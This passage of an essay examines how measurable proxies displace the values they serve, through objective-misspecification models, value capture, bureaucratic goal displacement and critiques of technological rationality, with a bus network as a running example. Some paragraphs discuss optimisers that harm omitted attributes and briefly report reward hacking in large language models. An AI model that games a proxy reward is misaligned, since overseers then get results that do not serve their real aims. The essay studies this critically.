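The agency can add the missing value to its objective, but the value may still have no effect on the result. Suppose the agency counts each outlying trip as *w* ordinary trips. An outlying hour is then worth 20*w* and a trunk hour is worth 60. If *w* is less than 3, the outlying route still gets nothing, and if *w* is more than 3, it gets all 100 hours. If each extra trunk hour brings fewer passengers than the last, the allocation changes more gradually with *w*, but somebody still has to choose the weight.

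The agency could avoid weights by looking for Pareto-efficient plans, but that would not help it choose. Every way of dividing the 100 hours is Pareto-efficient, because adding an hour to one route takes one from the other.

Kulynych and colleagues imagine a well-meaning provider that maximises both its own benefit and society's, and chooses, among the Pareto-efficient plans, the one it thinks best for society. The provider may still do harm if it misunderstands what people need. A system for dispatching police patrols might have the same false-alarm rate in every district and still send too many officers to minority neighbourhoods. Sometimes the aim itself is harmful. For example, distributing unsafe housing, even fairly, would harm everyone who received it.

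Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest, but have not tested, combining several measures of the same goal so that their errors partly cancel out. This should work best when the errors are unrelated. Averaging farebox revenue, ticket sales and passenger counts, for example, will still leave out people who stay at home because there is no bus, since all three measures omit them.

### Stopping at good enough

Simon's alternative to maximising was satisficing, which means accepting an option that is good enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do not discuss it, but their website example suggests why it might help, since the early gains were real and the harm came from continuing to optimise. In the version with numbers above, an algorithm that stopped once revenue and engagement added up to 10 would reach the best possible total of 20. Stopping anywhere up to 14 would leave the site no worse off than at the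 start.

To find the best stopping point, the designers would need to know the value of diversity and well-being, which they left out because these were hard to measure. Stopping early is more cautious, but not always safe. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a wasteful robot could do great damage to an omitted attribute for a tiny gain on the objective, so in the worst case the person should switch it off immediately. Their more hopeful results assume an efficient robot, which protects omitted attributes by taking from them only what it needs for the others.

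Satisficing also leaves a choice open. If the bus agency asks only for 5,000 trips, it can run anything from 0 to 25 hours on the outlying route. A planner who cares about the clinic can choose 25, which makes it easier to separate the two values in practice, but the target also allows a planner who doesn't care to choose 0.

### Revising the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main remedy is for a person to check the results at regular intervals and change the objective. At each check, the person chooses the attributes that currently offer the most value for the capacity they use. On the website, these are revenue and engagement at the start, when there is little of either. Once all four attributes reach 5, none deserves priority, and the person should stop the algorithm. The two researchers prove that this method brings steady improvement as long as some attributes deserve priority,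 the robot wastes nothing, and the world changes little between checks.

Another remedy is to forbid the robot to change any omitted attribute. Any gain on the objective is then a real gain, as long as the objective correctly values the attributes it includes. Combined with regular revision of the objective, this leads to the best possible state in the model. But the paper acknowledges that it is hard to make a robot leave a large and unknown set of things alone. And without more money, the bus agency can only add an hour to the trunk route by taking it from somewhere else.

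Experience with language models is less encouraging than the proofs. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that repeatedly retraining the reward on new human feedback slowed the growth of the gap between the proxy and the true reward, but each round helped less than the last. The proofs assume that the person can see the whole state of the world and knows what matters in it, whereas human feedback is only a sample of people's judgements.

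Revision is still the most promising of these remedies, because it does not require anyone to write a complete objective in advance. A bus agency could survey its outlying districts every year and change the timetable when people could not reach the clinic. It would need money for the survey and the authority to accept fewer trips. Its planners would also have to keep caring about access between surveys. They might come to care about ridership instead, an example of what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture. They could then revise the objective every year without ever adding access to it.

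## How means become ends in people and organisations

Planners can come to want ridership for its own sake without deciding to, and they may not notice the change. Philosophers and sociologists have explained such changes in several ways, which differ on who changes, what replaces what, and whether people would still endorse the original end on reflection. These explanations bear mainly on separation in practice, since people can stop considering the value a technology or institution is meant to serve when they make decisions, even if they can still say what that value is.

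### Money as the means that becomes an end

In chapter 4 of *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill observed that many people want to possess money more than to spend it. He explained this by association: people first want money because it leads to other pleasures, and in time they come to enjoy simply having it. Mill was defending the view that people desire nothing except happiness, so he said that for such people money has become a part of happiness.

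The sociologist Georg Simmel argued in *The Philosophy of Money* that people come to feel about a means as they feel about the end it leads to, because a feeling about one thing readily spreads to whatever people connect with it. For example, a whole family shares in the disgrace of one member, and readers overrate the minor works of a great poet.

Simmel added that treating means as ends is useful. Keeping a distant purpose in mind takes effort that could go into the work at hand, so people usually serve a purpose best by treating the next step towards it as if it were the end. Without this habit, he thought, humanity would never have got beyond the simplest tasks. But as competition and the division of labour lengthen the chain of means, more and more people spend their lives on the early steps and lose sight of what the steps are for.

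Money is the extreme case of a means becoming an end because it serves almost every purpose. The more things it can buy, the more reason people have to want it before they know what they will buy. Simmel concluded that money had become the final purpose for most people because it is purely a means. He thought this depended on the economy. The ancient Greeks lived mainly from the land and thought of money as something to spend, so they never came to value it for its own sake to the same degree.

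Simmel's evidence consists of illustrations, and he had no way of knowing what most people's final purpose was. But he suggested a way to tell whether a means has become an end. If people value something only as a means, they stop valuing it once they find a better and easier way to the same end. Suppose the bus planners learn that a shared taxi would get more patients to the clinic for the same money, although the network would carry fewer passengers overall. Planners who still care most about access will welcome the taxi. If they object to losing passengers, and neither their budget nor some other purpose such as cleaner air depends on passenger numbers, ridership has probably become an end for them.

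### Rules that officials come to value for themselves

In *Social Theory and Social Structure*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1957) found a similar change in officials and traced it to how bureaucracies train and reward them. His argument, first published in 1940, starts from Max Weber's account of bureaucracy as precise and reliable.

An office can be reliable only if its staff follow the rules. To ensure this, managers encourage a stronger devotion to duty than the work strictly needs, much as an engineer adds a margin of safety to a bridge. Pensions, regular pay rises and promotion by seniority also reward people who keep to the rules. Officials then transfer their feelings from the organisation's aims to the rules themselves, a process Merton called displacement of goals. They apply a rule even in cases that nobody foresaw when it was written, and there the discipline that usually makes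 the office efficient makes it inefficient.

His example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian-born pilot on Richard Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen had declared in 1927 that he intended to become an American citizen, which required five years of continuous residence. He spent part of that time in Antarctica with Byrd's American expedition, and officials ruled that he had been out of the country.

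The ruling was absurdly hard on Balchen, but it is weak evidence that the officials had come to value the rule for its own sake. They gave a policy reason, which was that treating the expedition's base as American soil would have meant interfering in an international question. So officials who regretted the result might have made the same ruling.

Merton thought that people inside an organisation seldom fully realise that its rules have become inadequate. If so, most of them presumably still endorse the purpose of a rule and believe they are serving it.

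### Reverse adaptation

Merton's officials keep the old purpose in name. But in *Autonomous Technology*, Langdon Winner (1977) worried that people also change their purposes to suit the means they have, which he called reverse adaptation. In a passage that Mars Hill Audio reprints, he says that people come to treat the standards of technical work as central to their lives and pursue efficiency, speed and precise measurement for their own sake, even where they would once have thought them out of place.

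Winner also thinks that technological societies tend to arrange decisions so that only instrumental concerns affect the result. Following Jacques Ellul, a French critic of technological society, he connects this with the success of modern techniques. Because people have such effective means, they assume they already know their ends and argue only about methods. Their institutions gradually lose the ability to reconsider what they are for.

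A city council might set out to provide buses for the people who need them, then come to choose routes by whether they will fill a bus. If it then defines a needed route as one that fills a bus, it has changed its end to suit its means. If the councillors sincerely endorse the new definition, reminding them of their official purpose will not help, because they believe they are achieving it.

Winner's claim about people needs different evidence from his claim about institutions. To show that people's values have changed, a researcher has to find out what they wanted before and after. A researcher can show that a procedure ignores purposes just by examining it, even if everyone who takes part privately dislikes it. Winner complains in his introduction that much social science about technology consists of skilful measurement instead of an earnest effort to understand. These researchers may have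 come to value measurement for its own sake, or they may only have learned what journals will publish.

### Value capture

C. Thi Nguyen's *Value Capture* (2024) describes how people and groups whose values are rich, subtle or still forming can let a simplified version of those values dominate their decisions in the relevant area. The simplified version, typically a number, comes from an institution or something else in their surroundings, and they don't adapt it to their own circumstances. For example, a relative of Nguyen's went on holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. The friends refused to go to the opera with her because it involved too little walking.

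A person can use a number as a target without value capture. Someone who wants to feel fitter can aim at a daily step count, check after a few months whether she feels fitter, and change or drop the target if she doesn't. Nguyen calls this the controlled use of a proxy. An applicant who wants to work for immigration reform may prefer a prestigious law school because it will give her influence, but she will accept a lower-ranked one that prepares her better for that work.

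Nguyen distinguishes two forms of capture. In wholesale capture, people come to describe their values differently, as when someone enters a career for the joy of it and ends up caring only about the money. In application capture, they describe their values as before but use a number to decide whether they are living up to them. A scholar may sincerely say she cares about truth and wisdom, yet judge each of her articles by its citation count.

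People often accept capture willingly. Many buy Fitbits to motivate themselves to walk. Nguyen also thinks numbers are attractive because they make success clear and easy to explain to others, and because people tend to believe whatever they can easily understand.

| | Who changes | What replaces what | Whether they still endorse the original end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of means into ends | Anyone working through a long chain of means | Money, or another means, replaces what it was for | Perhaps, but it has dropped out of mind |
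| Displacement of goals | Officials | Keeping a rule replaces the rule's purpose | Usually, and they think they are serving it |
| Reverse adaptation | People in technological societies, and their institutions | An end that suits the available methods replaces an earlier one | Not if they have redefined it |
| Value capture | A person or a group | An unmodified outside standard, often a number, replaces a richer value | No in wholesale capture, yes in application capture |

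### Law schools and their applicants

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder have studied how American law schools respond to the *U.S. News & World Report* rankings. They had been collecting qualitative evidence since 2003, according to the Obermann Center (2013). ABA Journal's *Law Deans Hate Rankings, but Help Perpetuate Them, Article Says* reports that they interviewed 137 administrators and faculty members. They also read online discussions among law school applicants.

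Most of the law schools had adopted strategies to manipulate their rank, and many spent heavily on improving it. They could, for example, manipulate the reported share of graduates who found jobs. *U.S. News* and the American Bar Association later tightened the rules so that a job in a beauty salon no longer counted the same as one in a law firm. In *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), a news report reposted by GSRA, Sauder says that schools respond to such improvements by finding new ways to game the measures.

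Gaming of this kind does not show that anyone's values have changed. Contexts' *Rating the Rankings* says that most educators criticise the methods behind such rankings and resent their influence, but cannot safely ignore them. A law school that fell in the rankings quickly lost donations and applicants. Espeland and Sauder found that most schools with distinctive missions, such as serving poor communities nearby, eventually gave them up and reorganised around the ranking formula. As Nguyen points out, administrators could have done this without changing their own values.

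Nguyen thinks applicants changed more deeply. Before the rankings existed, choosing between schools with different missions often made people ask what they wanted from a legal education. Afterwards, most seemed to assume they should go to the "best" school, meaning the highest-ranked one. Many had probably never had a settled aim for the ranking to replace. Nguyen counts this as value capture too, because the ranking cuts short the process of forming an aim.

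This is plausible, but forum posts are limited evidence for it. Employers care about rank too, so an applicant who talks of nothing else may be thinking of a job. The applicants who post most may also be the ones most anxious about rank. In *Do Rankings Matter?*, Sauder and Lancaster studied how the rankings affect applicants' and schools' admissions decisions, treating rank as a signal. People can use a signal without valuing it for its own sake, so an effect on applications would not show capture either. Following Simmel's suggestion, better evidence would be an applicant turning down a lower-ranked school that she knew would serve her career and her interests better, because rank would then have become an end for her.

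Nguyen gives another example, in which money and jobs matter less. The United Nations publishes the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. The committee behind it issued a long report warning that the ranking was a gross simplification. The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry found that governments largely ignored the report and worked hard to climb the ranking, although no concrete reward depended on their rank. This suggests that a published rank can influence people without any payment, though ministers may have made a calculated effort to gain prestige.

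By his account, his own career is a case of wholesale capture. 99% Invisible's *The Score* describes how he came to assume that success in philosophy meant climbing the rankings, although nobody had told him to care about them. He became so bored with his writing that he nearly left the profession, then gave up the rankings to follow his curiosity. One person's recollection cannot show how common capture is, but it is an example of recovery.

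### Waiting times in English hospitals

Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood's *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006) examined the British government's targets for the National Health Service in England. From 2001 to 2005 the government rated each hospital trust, the body that runs one or more hospitals, from zero to three stars, and the chief executive of a trust with no stars could lose their job. Bevan and Hood relied on official statistics, audits and parliamentary inquiries, and did not survey managers about their values.

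The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to about 5 per cent in 2004. But some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until they could be sure of treating them within four hours of admission. Auditors found that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patients. One eye hospital met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover, and at least 25 patients lost some or all of their sight over two years.

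Goodhart's law would lead us to expect managers to game waiting-list targets, whatever they cared about. Bevan and Hood described one type of manager, the "reactive gamer", who broadly shares the government's goals but will cheat given a reason and an opportunity. A manager who alters a waiting list must still distinguish the list from the actual wait, even though patients' needs no longer guide what she does.

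The eye hospital is harder to classify. Its managers may have cancelled the follow-up appointments reluctantly, to protect their jobs. Or they may have come to judge the hospital by how soon it saw new patients, and believed they were running it well. The second would be application capture. We cannot tell which is right from the number of patients harmed. To find out, someone would have had to ask the managers what they considered good care.

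### When a means turned end is a gain

A person who takes up carpentry to earn a living may come to care about making a good joint even where nobody will see it. This turns a means into an end, and most people would think her life better for it. Mill thought virtue could become an end in the same way. People may first be honest because honesty benefits them, but he held that society gains a great deal when they come to love virtue for itself.

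Simmel went further and argued that every end is a means to something else. Each satisfaction gives way to a new want, so people choose almost arbitrarily where to stop and call something final. If he was right, there is nothing especially irrational about stopping at money. But by the same argument, we could excuse a planner who stops at ridership and forgets the patients. Even if people keep finding new wants, it doesn't follow that every stopping point is equally good.

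Pride in a craft is not always good. Merton observed that even pickpockets take pride in a difficult theft, such as emptying the left front trouser pocket, despite the extra risk. He thought the same kind of pride leads officials to resist changes to their routines. The carpenter's case is better mainly because she gained a new end and kept the old one. She still earns a living, and her customers get better furniture.

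Nguyen judges an end by whether it fits the person who has it. He relies on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who argues that people try out goals and learn from their interest or boredom which ones suit them. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he adopted the usual aim of moving up a scale of difficulty, and it made him miserable. He then began looking for elegant climbs that he could do with control, and flourished. Official metrics are hard to adjust in this way. Fitbit users, for example, can't change what the device counts.

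But an end can fit a person without any adjustment. Nguyen grants that some climbers flourish by advancing up the scale. If one of them adopted that goal exactly as she found it and climbed according to it, she would seem to meet his definition of value capture without losing anything. He does not claim that capture is always wrong, and he thinks a precise shared target is worth its drawbacks for purposes such as raising vaccination rates.

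His argument also focuses on the people or groups whose values change, who may not be the ones who suffer. A planner who loves high ridership may enjoy her work more than a colleague who worries about access. But her enjoyment is no evidence that the change in her values was a gain, because the patients left without a bus suffer from it.

### Why games differ from institutional metrics

Games also give people simple goals and scores, and Nguyen has defended games at length. A chess player's goal is to checkmate her opponent, but her purpose may be to enjoy the struggle. Nguyen calls this striving play and contrasts it with achievement play, in which a person plays for the sake of winning.

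*The Score by C. Thi Nguyen*, a reader's notes on his 2026 book *The Score*, links the misery that metrics cause to a preference for achievement play and to the difficulty of opting out. An employee cannot escape her employer's metrics as easily as a chess player can leave a game. In an interview for Audible's *Once you know “The Score,” you’ll see it everywhere*, Nguyen says he worries that people stop choosing their own scoring systems and let large institutions set them.

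The difficulty of opting out seems to explain why people comply with a metric better than it explains why they come to believe in it. Anyone can take off a Fitbit, and Nguyen could have stopped climbing or ignored the difficulty scale, yet people still adopted these numbers as goals. Law school administrators could not opt out of the rankings, and many continued to resent them.

The contrast between goals and purposes is more useful. The end of a chess game gives the players an occasion to ask whether they enjoyed it. A step count starts again every morning and a ranking comes out every year, so people have to create that occasion themselves. This is a difference of degree, because someone can play chess for a decade without asking why.

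Games also differ from metrics in how they affect other people. Suppose a planner treats ridership as a game for three months, enjoys the challenge, and never mistakes the score for the purpose of the network. She has the attitude that Nguyen recommends to players. But if she cuts the clinic route to win, patients will miss their appointments, whereas capturing a chess piece harms no one. In most games, players therefore need only keep the goal separate from their purpose, but an institution also needs someone to let the purpose overrule the goal while the work is going on.

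### Keeping the served value in charge

People can fail to separate means from ends in practice even when their values have not changed. A dean may still believe in serving a poor neighbourhood but fill the school with students who have high test scores to protect its rank. Urging her to reflect on her values will not help, because she already knows what they are. She needs donors and applicants who do not punish the school for falling in the rankings. Reflection could help an applicant who has never thought about anything except rank, but removing the rewards might leave her wanting a high rank anyway.

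Nguyen's remedy of using a proxy in a controlled way is reasonable for people who can choose their own targets, but he is not optimistic about it. Near the end of *The Score*, he considers whether people can stop playing somebody else's game and writes, "It's incredibly hard, and I don't have a great answer here" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *Book Review*).

He is also doubtful about redesigning the metrics. Large institutions need information that staff in distant offices can understand and add up, so they leave out whatever depends on local knowledge. People in England once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than in a desert. The measure took account of what land was good for, but only local people could apply it. An acre is the same size everywhere, but it doesn't measure how many people the land can feed.

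People face this pressure even when they choose the target themselves. In a slightly fictionalised example, Nguyen and his colleagues campaigned to protect the humanities at their university. They settled on targets of 5 per cent more posts and a 20 per cent increase in the representation of people of colour among the faculty. Nguyen also wanted to ask for creative work, but nobody knew how to track it over the years.

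If Nguyen is right, metrics that work on a large scale cannot be designed without being narrow. The institutions that use them might still avoid that narrowness. Teachers can assess a student's work in written comments that suit her aims, and many could do so without giving a grade, but universities would then take much longer to compare thousands of applicants. The *U.S. News* editors could publish separate figures for cost, jobs and bar results without combining them into a rank, although readers might soon make rankings of their own. The studies of law schools and hospitals followed institutions under pressure from a metric, so they do not show how well such alternatives would work or what drawbacks they would have.

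## Whether efficiency governs modern society as a whole

Law schools and hospitals can lose sight of their purposes when an outside body ranks or scores them. Some social theorists go much further and claim that efficiency has come to govern whole societies. If they are right, a hospital that ignored its targets would still have to deal with funders, suppliers and a government that judged it by its efficiency. Their claim concerns whether built-in values can be separated from intended ones in practice and, in its strongest versions, in design as well.

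### Weber's two kinds of rationality

In an essay in *Negations* (1968), the philosopher Herbert Marcuse quotes the sociologist Max Weber's definitions of two kinds of economic rationality. An economy is formally rational to the degree that people can and do express its provision for needs in numbers. It is substantively rational to the degree that the way it provides for people satisfies some stated set of values. Weber did not say which values, so an egalitarian and an aristocrat could agree about an economy's accounts and disagree about whether it was substantively rational.

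Formal and substantive rationality can conflict in a market. A private bus company may know its profit on every route to the cent, and close the route to the clinic because too few patients can afford the fare. That decision is formally rational, but it is substantively irrational if sick people ought to get treatment. Weber pointed out that people without property normally work partly because they and their dependants risk going without, and an employer's accounts can be accurate without recording that risk.

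Weber thought bureaucracy the most formally rational kind of control because its precision, discipline and dependability let everyone who deals with an office predict what it will do. An official who judged each case on its merits might treat people more fairly, but nobody could predict her decisions. Weber added that a permanent official with technical training usually prevails over a minister without it. A government may therefore state the purpose of an office and still have little influence over its work.

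Marcuse objected that Weber's formal rationality was not purely formal. He argued that, by Weber's definition, a fully planned economy should be more rational than capitalism, because planners could calculate for everyone while a private firm calculates only its own profit. But Weber considered planning unrealistic. He held that in modern industry workers cannot own their tools and a private entrepreneur has to be in charge. Marcuse concluded that Weber had mistaken a fact about capitalism for a technical necessity.

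The first part of this objection is doubtful. Weber thought that reliable calculation needs money prices, and that useful prices come from competition between independent buyers and sellers. Planners who set every price themselves may have little idea what steel is worth compared with cement, even with plenty of numbers. The second part is stronger. A firm owned by its workers can buy and sell at market prices as easily as any other, so Weber's argument supports markets more strongly than it supports having bosses run firms.

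Under Weber's distinction, calculability and service to people are conceptually separable. He was pessimistic about the trend toward calculation, though he did not claim that it must always prevail. He wrote of an "iron cage" and expected socialism to need even more bureaucracy than capitalism.

### Ellul on the one best means

Jacques Ellul went further in *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954 and in English in 1964. He defined technique as all the methods, in every field of human activity, that people arrive at rationally and that have "absolute efficiency (for a given stage of development)". Technique includes office procedures, propaganda and athletic training as well as machines. According to *Ellul and Technique*, an introduction to his work, he thought that the search for the "one best means" in every activity began to change society in the eighteenth century. In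 the nineteenth, the bourgeoisie recognised it as the key to their commercial interests.

Ellul argued that people in such a society no longer really choose their methods. A carpenter might once have kept using a certain joint because his father used it. But Ellul thought that once somebody has measured the alternatives and found the most efficient one, the decision is effectively made. He compared this to the fact that four is greater than three, which isn't a matter of personal preference. Likewise, he thought that once surgeons can perform a new operation, whether to perform it is no longer an open question.

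Ellul also argued that no outside value can steer this process. He thought people stop using moral rules to judge techniques and come to judge the rules by whether they get in the way of technique. Techniques also depend on one another, so anyone who wants to give up one has to disturb many others. Fast machines, for example, need trained workers, timetables, credit and a state to coordinate them. In *The Technological System*, Ellul (1980) added that technology takes the meaning out of whatever it does not take over. A religious festival, for example, might survive only as a holiday that refreshes the workforce.

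The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* describes a conference on technology whose editor proposed the usual remedy, writing that people must put technology "in the control of reason". Ellul had sent an essay doubting that this was still possible. His definition of technique helps to explain the doubt, since a panel of experts with a rational method for controlling technology would be using one more technique.

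The philosopher Andrew Feenberg rejects Ellul's conclusions, but an example in his *Critical Theory of Technology* (1991) makes them more plausible. A family that eats fast food instead of cooking can get the same nourishment in less time. Feenberg points out that this counts as progress only if eating is mainly a way of taking in calories and the conversation at the table is an extra. By accepting a new way to provide dinner, the family has also accepted this new idea of what a meal is for, though they may never have decided to.

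But the comparison with three and four works only after someone has decided what to count, as with bus plans A and B. The fast-food family can also choose what to count. If they asked which kind of dinner gives them the most conversation for an hour's work, they would probably go on cooking.

People also knowingly choose inefficient methods, as McCormick did when he used his moulding machines to help break a union. Ellul could reply that efficiency prevailed in the end, because McCormick later gave the machines up. But by then they had helped him gain the power he wanted over his workers.

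### Whether technical reason could be different

Marcuse shared much of Ellul's alarm but blamed a particular kind of society. In an early article, Marcuse (1941) treated technique as politically neutral. By the time of *One-Dimensional Man*, he thought that even pure science was closely connected to the domination of people.

Marcuse (1964) begins his argument in *One-Dimensional Man* with modern physics. Galileo and his successors described nature in quantities and dropped the older idea that natural things have purposes of their own. Science then offered no way to determine what was good, and values came to seem matters of preference. Nature became material that people could predict, control and put to almost any use. Marcuse calls this outlook a "technological a priori" because scientists approached nature as something to control before anyone had a particular machine in mind.

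Marcuse then connects the control of nature with the control of people. As science reduced nature to quantities, employers came to treat workers as so many hours of labour. Workers now have to do what the equipment requires instead of obeying a lord, and because the equipment also makes their lives more comfortable, their obedience seems reasonable. He concludes that domination now extends itself "not only through technology but as technology".

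Marcuse thought that people could break this connection because it arose in history. In a peaceful society without class rule, scientists would develop different concepts of nature and "establish essentially different facts". People would also work with nature's own possibilities instead of treating it as raw material. Feenberg (1996), in *Marcuse or Habermas*, illustrates the idea with architecture. Mies van der Rohe's buildings present technology as sheer power, while Frank Lloyd Wright's are designed to fit people into their surroundings.

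Marcuse's argument from the neutrality of science to domination is weak. If people can use scientific knowledge for almost any purpose, they can use it to free workers as well as to control them, and Marcuse accepts that a computer can serve a capitalist or a socialist administration. His idea that science could establish different facts is also hard to believe if he means that a boiler would burst at a different pressure under socialism. He may mean only that scientists with other aims would ask other questions, and so discover facts that nobody looks for now. That is plausible, but it requires different research programmes, not a different kind of reason.

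Jürgen Habermas, a fellow member of the Frankfurt School of social theorists, criticised Marcuse in a 1968 essay, "Technology and Science as 'Ideology'". Following the anthropologist Arnold Gehlen, Habermas held that people develop technology by supplementing the powers of the human body and mind with one device after another. He therefore saw technology as a project of "the human species as a whole", and thought that no class or period could have had a fundamentally different one. Habermas also thought that Marcuse was wrongly applying a model of human communication to nature, since people can reason with one another but can only observe and act on something like a river.

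Habermas located the fault in the spread of technical thinking to matters that people ought to settle by discussion. He already distinguished two concepts of rationalisation in 1968, according to an essay in the Los Angeles Review of Books. Technical action becomes more rational as people get better at controlling things, and social life does so as they become freer to discuss their rules and aims. In the bus network, for example, the fuel consumption of a bus is a technical matter, but the citizens should discuss whether the city owes the outlying district a service. If the agency uses its scheduling software to settle both, it takes the second decision away from the citizens.

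Feenberg defends Marcuse against part of this criticism. He says Marcuse proposed only recognising that natural things have potentialities that deserve some respect, not talking to nature. Habermas could accept that engineers might design machines differently to protect the environment. The remaining dispute is whether a different design would involve a different kind of technical reason.

The assembly line, which Feenberg discusses in *Democratic Rationalization*, is a good test case. It replaces skilled work with simple tasks and sets everyone's pace, which raises output when workers have no stake in the firm and managers have to keep them working. Feenberg argues that members of a cooperative would not see it as an advance, because they would have their own reasons to work hard. Habermas could answer that the line's designers used ordinary technical reasoning to serve the employers' ends,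 and Marcuse that those ends have become part of how engineers learn to define a productive factory.

Habermas and Marcuse could both be right, because they mean different things by technical reason. There is only one kind, as Habermas says, if it means working out which actions will bring about a given result, but it varies with the society, as Marcuse says, if it means the standards that engineers learn and apply. The value of controlling workers can then be separated in thought from the value of making cars, but a conventionally trained engineer may never separate them in practice.

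Habermas's remedy is incomplete because citizens who protect public debate from technical thinking may still leave the factory as it is. Agger (1976), in *Marcuse & Habermas on New Science*, sided with Marcuse partly because he thought rejecting the idea of a new technology led to mere political reform. But many reforms, such as a law giving workers a say in their factory's layout, also change technology, without waiting for a new science.

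### Feenberg's reply and his two cases

Feenberg's answer to Ellul, Marcuse and Habermas begins with how people choose particular designs. In *Democratic Rationalization*, he argues that engineers can usually solve a problem in several ways. Technical criteria rule out the designs that fail, but social groups with different interests choose among the rest.

His first illustration is the early bicycle. A bicycle with a high front wheel was faster but less stable, which suited sportsmen, while one with wheels of equal size was safer and suited people who wanted transport. The two designs competed for years. After the safer one won, engineers improved it in many ways, and the high-wheeler came to look like a clumsy early stage of the modern bicycle, even though it had met a different need.

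Once such a choice is settled, it becomes part of specifications, standards and work habits. Feenberg calls the result a technical code. Engineers who follow the code may see only a requirement about materials or dimensions, even though a political struggle determined it.

Steamboat boilers are his main example. In the early nineteenth century, the United States had few paved roads and many rivers, so steamboats were as important as cars and aeroplanes are today. Their boilers often exploded when they grew old or crews pushed them too hard. After several deadly accidents in 1816, Philadelphia asked experts how to design a safer boiler. Congress later commissioned a study from the Franklin Institute, which made detailed recommendations in 1837. Boilermakers and steamboat owners resisted, and the government hesitated to interfere with private property.

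Congress did not pass effective laws until 1852. By Feenberg's count, steamboat accidents had killed 5,000 people since that first inquiry. Passengers kept travelling in growing numbers, which the owners took as a sign of confidence, but politicians won votes by demanding safety. Once the law required thicker boiler walls and safety valves, the accident rate fell sharply. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers eventually issued uniform codes, and a boiler that did not meet them no longer counted as a proper boiler.

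This is good evidence against the idea that the most efficient method is chosen automatically. Engineers knew how to build safer boilers at least fifteen years before the law required them, but owners kept using cheaper ones. Which boiler was more efficient depended on whether passengers' lives counted, and Congress settled that by law.

Feenberg also denies that the change was a trade-off of money against safety. He says that nobody now itemises the cost of a safety valve, and that an owner who leaves one out to save money is committing a crime. He is right about how people come to think of a standard, but a thick boiler wall still takes more iron than a thin one, and passengers pay for that iron even if no bill lists it. The case shows that people can make a cost permanent and stop arguing about it.

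Feenberg's other case is child labour in England. In the debate on the Factory Bill of 1844, Lord Ashley argued for limits on working hours. He said that improvements in machinery tended to replace men with women and children, and he feared what this would do to later generations. He was also outraged that women in the factories were forming clubs and meeting to drink, sing and smoke.

Factory owners treated child workers as a requirement of their machines. They said it would be inefficient to use adults for work that children did as well or better, and predicted that regulation would bring poverty, unemployment and the loss of foreign trade. Sir James Graham argued that shorter hours for women and children would lower wages, would leave owners too little time to recover the cost of their machinery, and would be fatal in the race with foreign competitors. Opponents of regulation said it rested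 on a "false principle of humanity".

According to Feenberg, the predicted disaster did not follow after Parliament restricted child labour. Owners got more work out of each hour. Children went to school and later started work with more skill and discipline, which engineers came to assume when they designed new machines. Nobody in the rich countries now proposes bringing back child labour to hold down prices.

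The 1844 Act shortened children's hours but did not ban their work, and Parliament removed them from the factories in stages over many decades. Machinery, wages and schooling changed at the same time, so nobody can tell from this case what effect the restrictions alone had. But the factory system did continue without child labour, which the owners had claimed was impossible.

Users can redirect a technology too. The French telephone company designed its Minitel terminals in the 1980s for rational consumers who would use them to get information from databases. Many subscribers instead used them mainly for anonymous conversation with strangers, in search of company and sex.

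In *Questioning Technology*, Feenberg accepts that an obsession with efficiency is common in modern society and has influenced many devices. But he thinks Ellul mistakes that attitude for the essence of technology, because Ellul sees technology as planners and managers do. A builder may think of a house as wiring, heating and plumbing, but the people who live there also know it as a home, and what they want from a home affects how builders design later houses.

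Feenberg's objection to Habermas is that confining technology to its own sphere leaves it unchanged there. People would also find it hard to agree on which activities to protect. Feenberg asks whether they should include childbirth, the family, politics or religious tradition. He adds a more paradoxical objection, that protecting something from technology may be a subtler way of using that thing, as when somebody returns to her family's religion because her life lacks meaning. This is not convincing as a general point, since a woman may return to her church because she believes its teaching, and a city may leave a wood alone for the wood's own sake.

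### How a defender of Ellul could answer

A defender of Ellul could point out that the changes in both of Feenberg's cases increased efficiency. Safer boilers stopped wrecking boats, and educated workers could run more productive machines. Feenberg also expects that better designs will usually remove most of the cost of a new standard. On this reading, society accepts a value such as safety only when engineers can make it profitable.

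The boiler case does not fit this reading well, because the owners bore the loss of their boats and still thought safer boilers were too expensive, and Congress overruled them. The defender could say that Congress was protecting the efficiency of the whole country, since 5,000 deaths were a waste to it. But then "efficiency" includes whatever voters care about, and the claim that efficiency governs society no longer conflicts with the claim that people's values do.

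The defender could also say that regulation is itself a technique. The Franklin Institute ran tests, engineers drew up uniform codes and inspectors enforced them. But if every limit on an efficient method counts as more technique, no event could be evidence against Ellul's thesis, and it would mean little more than that modern people do things methodically.

A narrower version of this reply is harder to answer. If only values that fit into standards can influence technology, other values will lose ground even where people are free to choose among designs. Legislators could express safety as a thickness of iron and childhood as a minimum age, so both could enter a technical code, but nobody has found a comparable specification for the conversation at a family dinner. Nguyen's observation that large institutions need information they can add up supports this worry. Minitel users, however, got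 the companionship they wanted without anyone writing it into a standard, which suggests that values can also influence technology in other ways.

Two large historical experiments also seem to favour Ellul. From the late nineteenth century, Japan imported Western technology to protect its independence, and by the 1940s some of its leading intellectuals hoped to create a modern society that was not Western. Feenberg says they produced no concrete alternative. The Soviet Union adopted Western methods to build communism and ended up with much the same authoritarian factories as the West. Feenberg attributes these results to both states taking over existing technology and using it from the top down. A democratic society might do better, but since no country has tried this on a comparable scale, he cannot show that it would.

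In the foreword to the American edition of *The Technological Society*, Ellul denied that he was a fatalist, as critics often call him, and said that his forecast would fail if enough people recognised the threat and asserted their freedom. In *From the Question Concerning Technology to the Quest for a Democratic Technology*, Iain Thomson similarly argues that Feenberg exaggerates the fatalism of Martin Heidegger, the German philosopher whom Feenberg often groups with Ellul. If Ellul was describing a tendency that people can resist, the boiler laws are an example of resistance and do not refute him. But neither Ellul's argument nor Feenberg's handful of cases shows how strong that tendency is, because neither measures how often efficiency prevails over other values.

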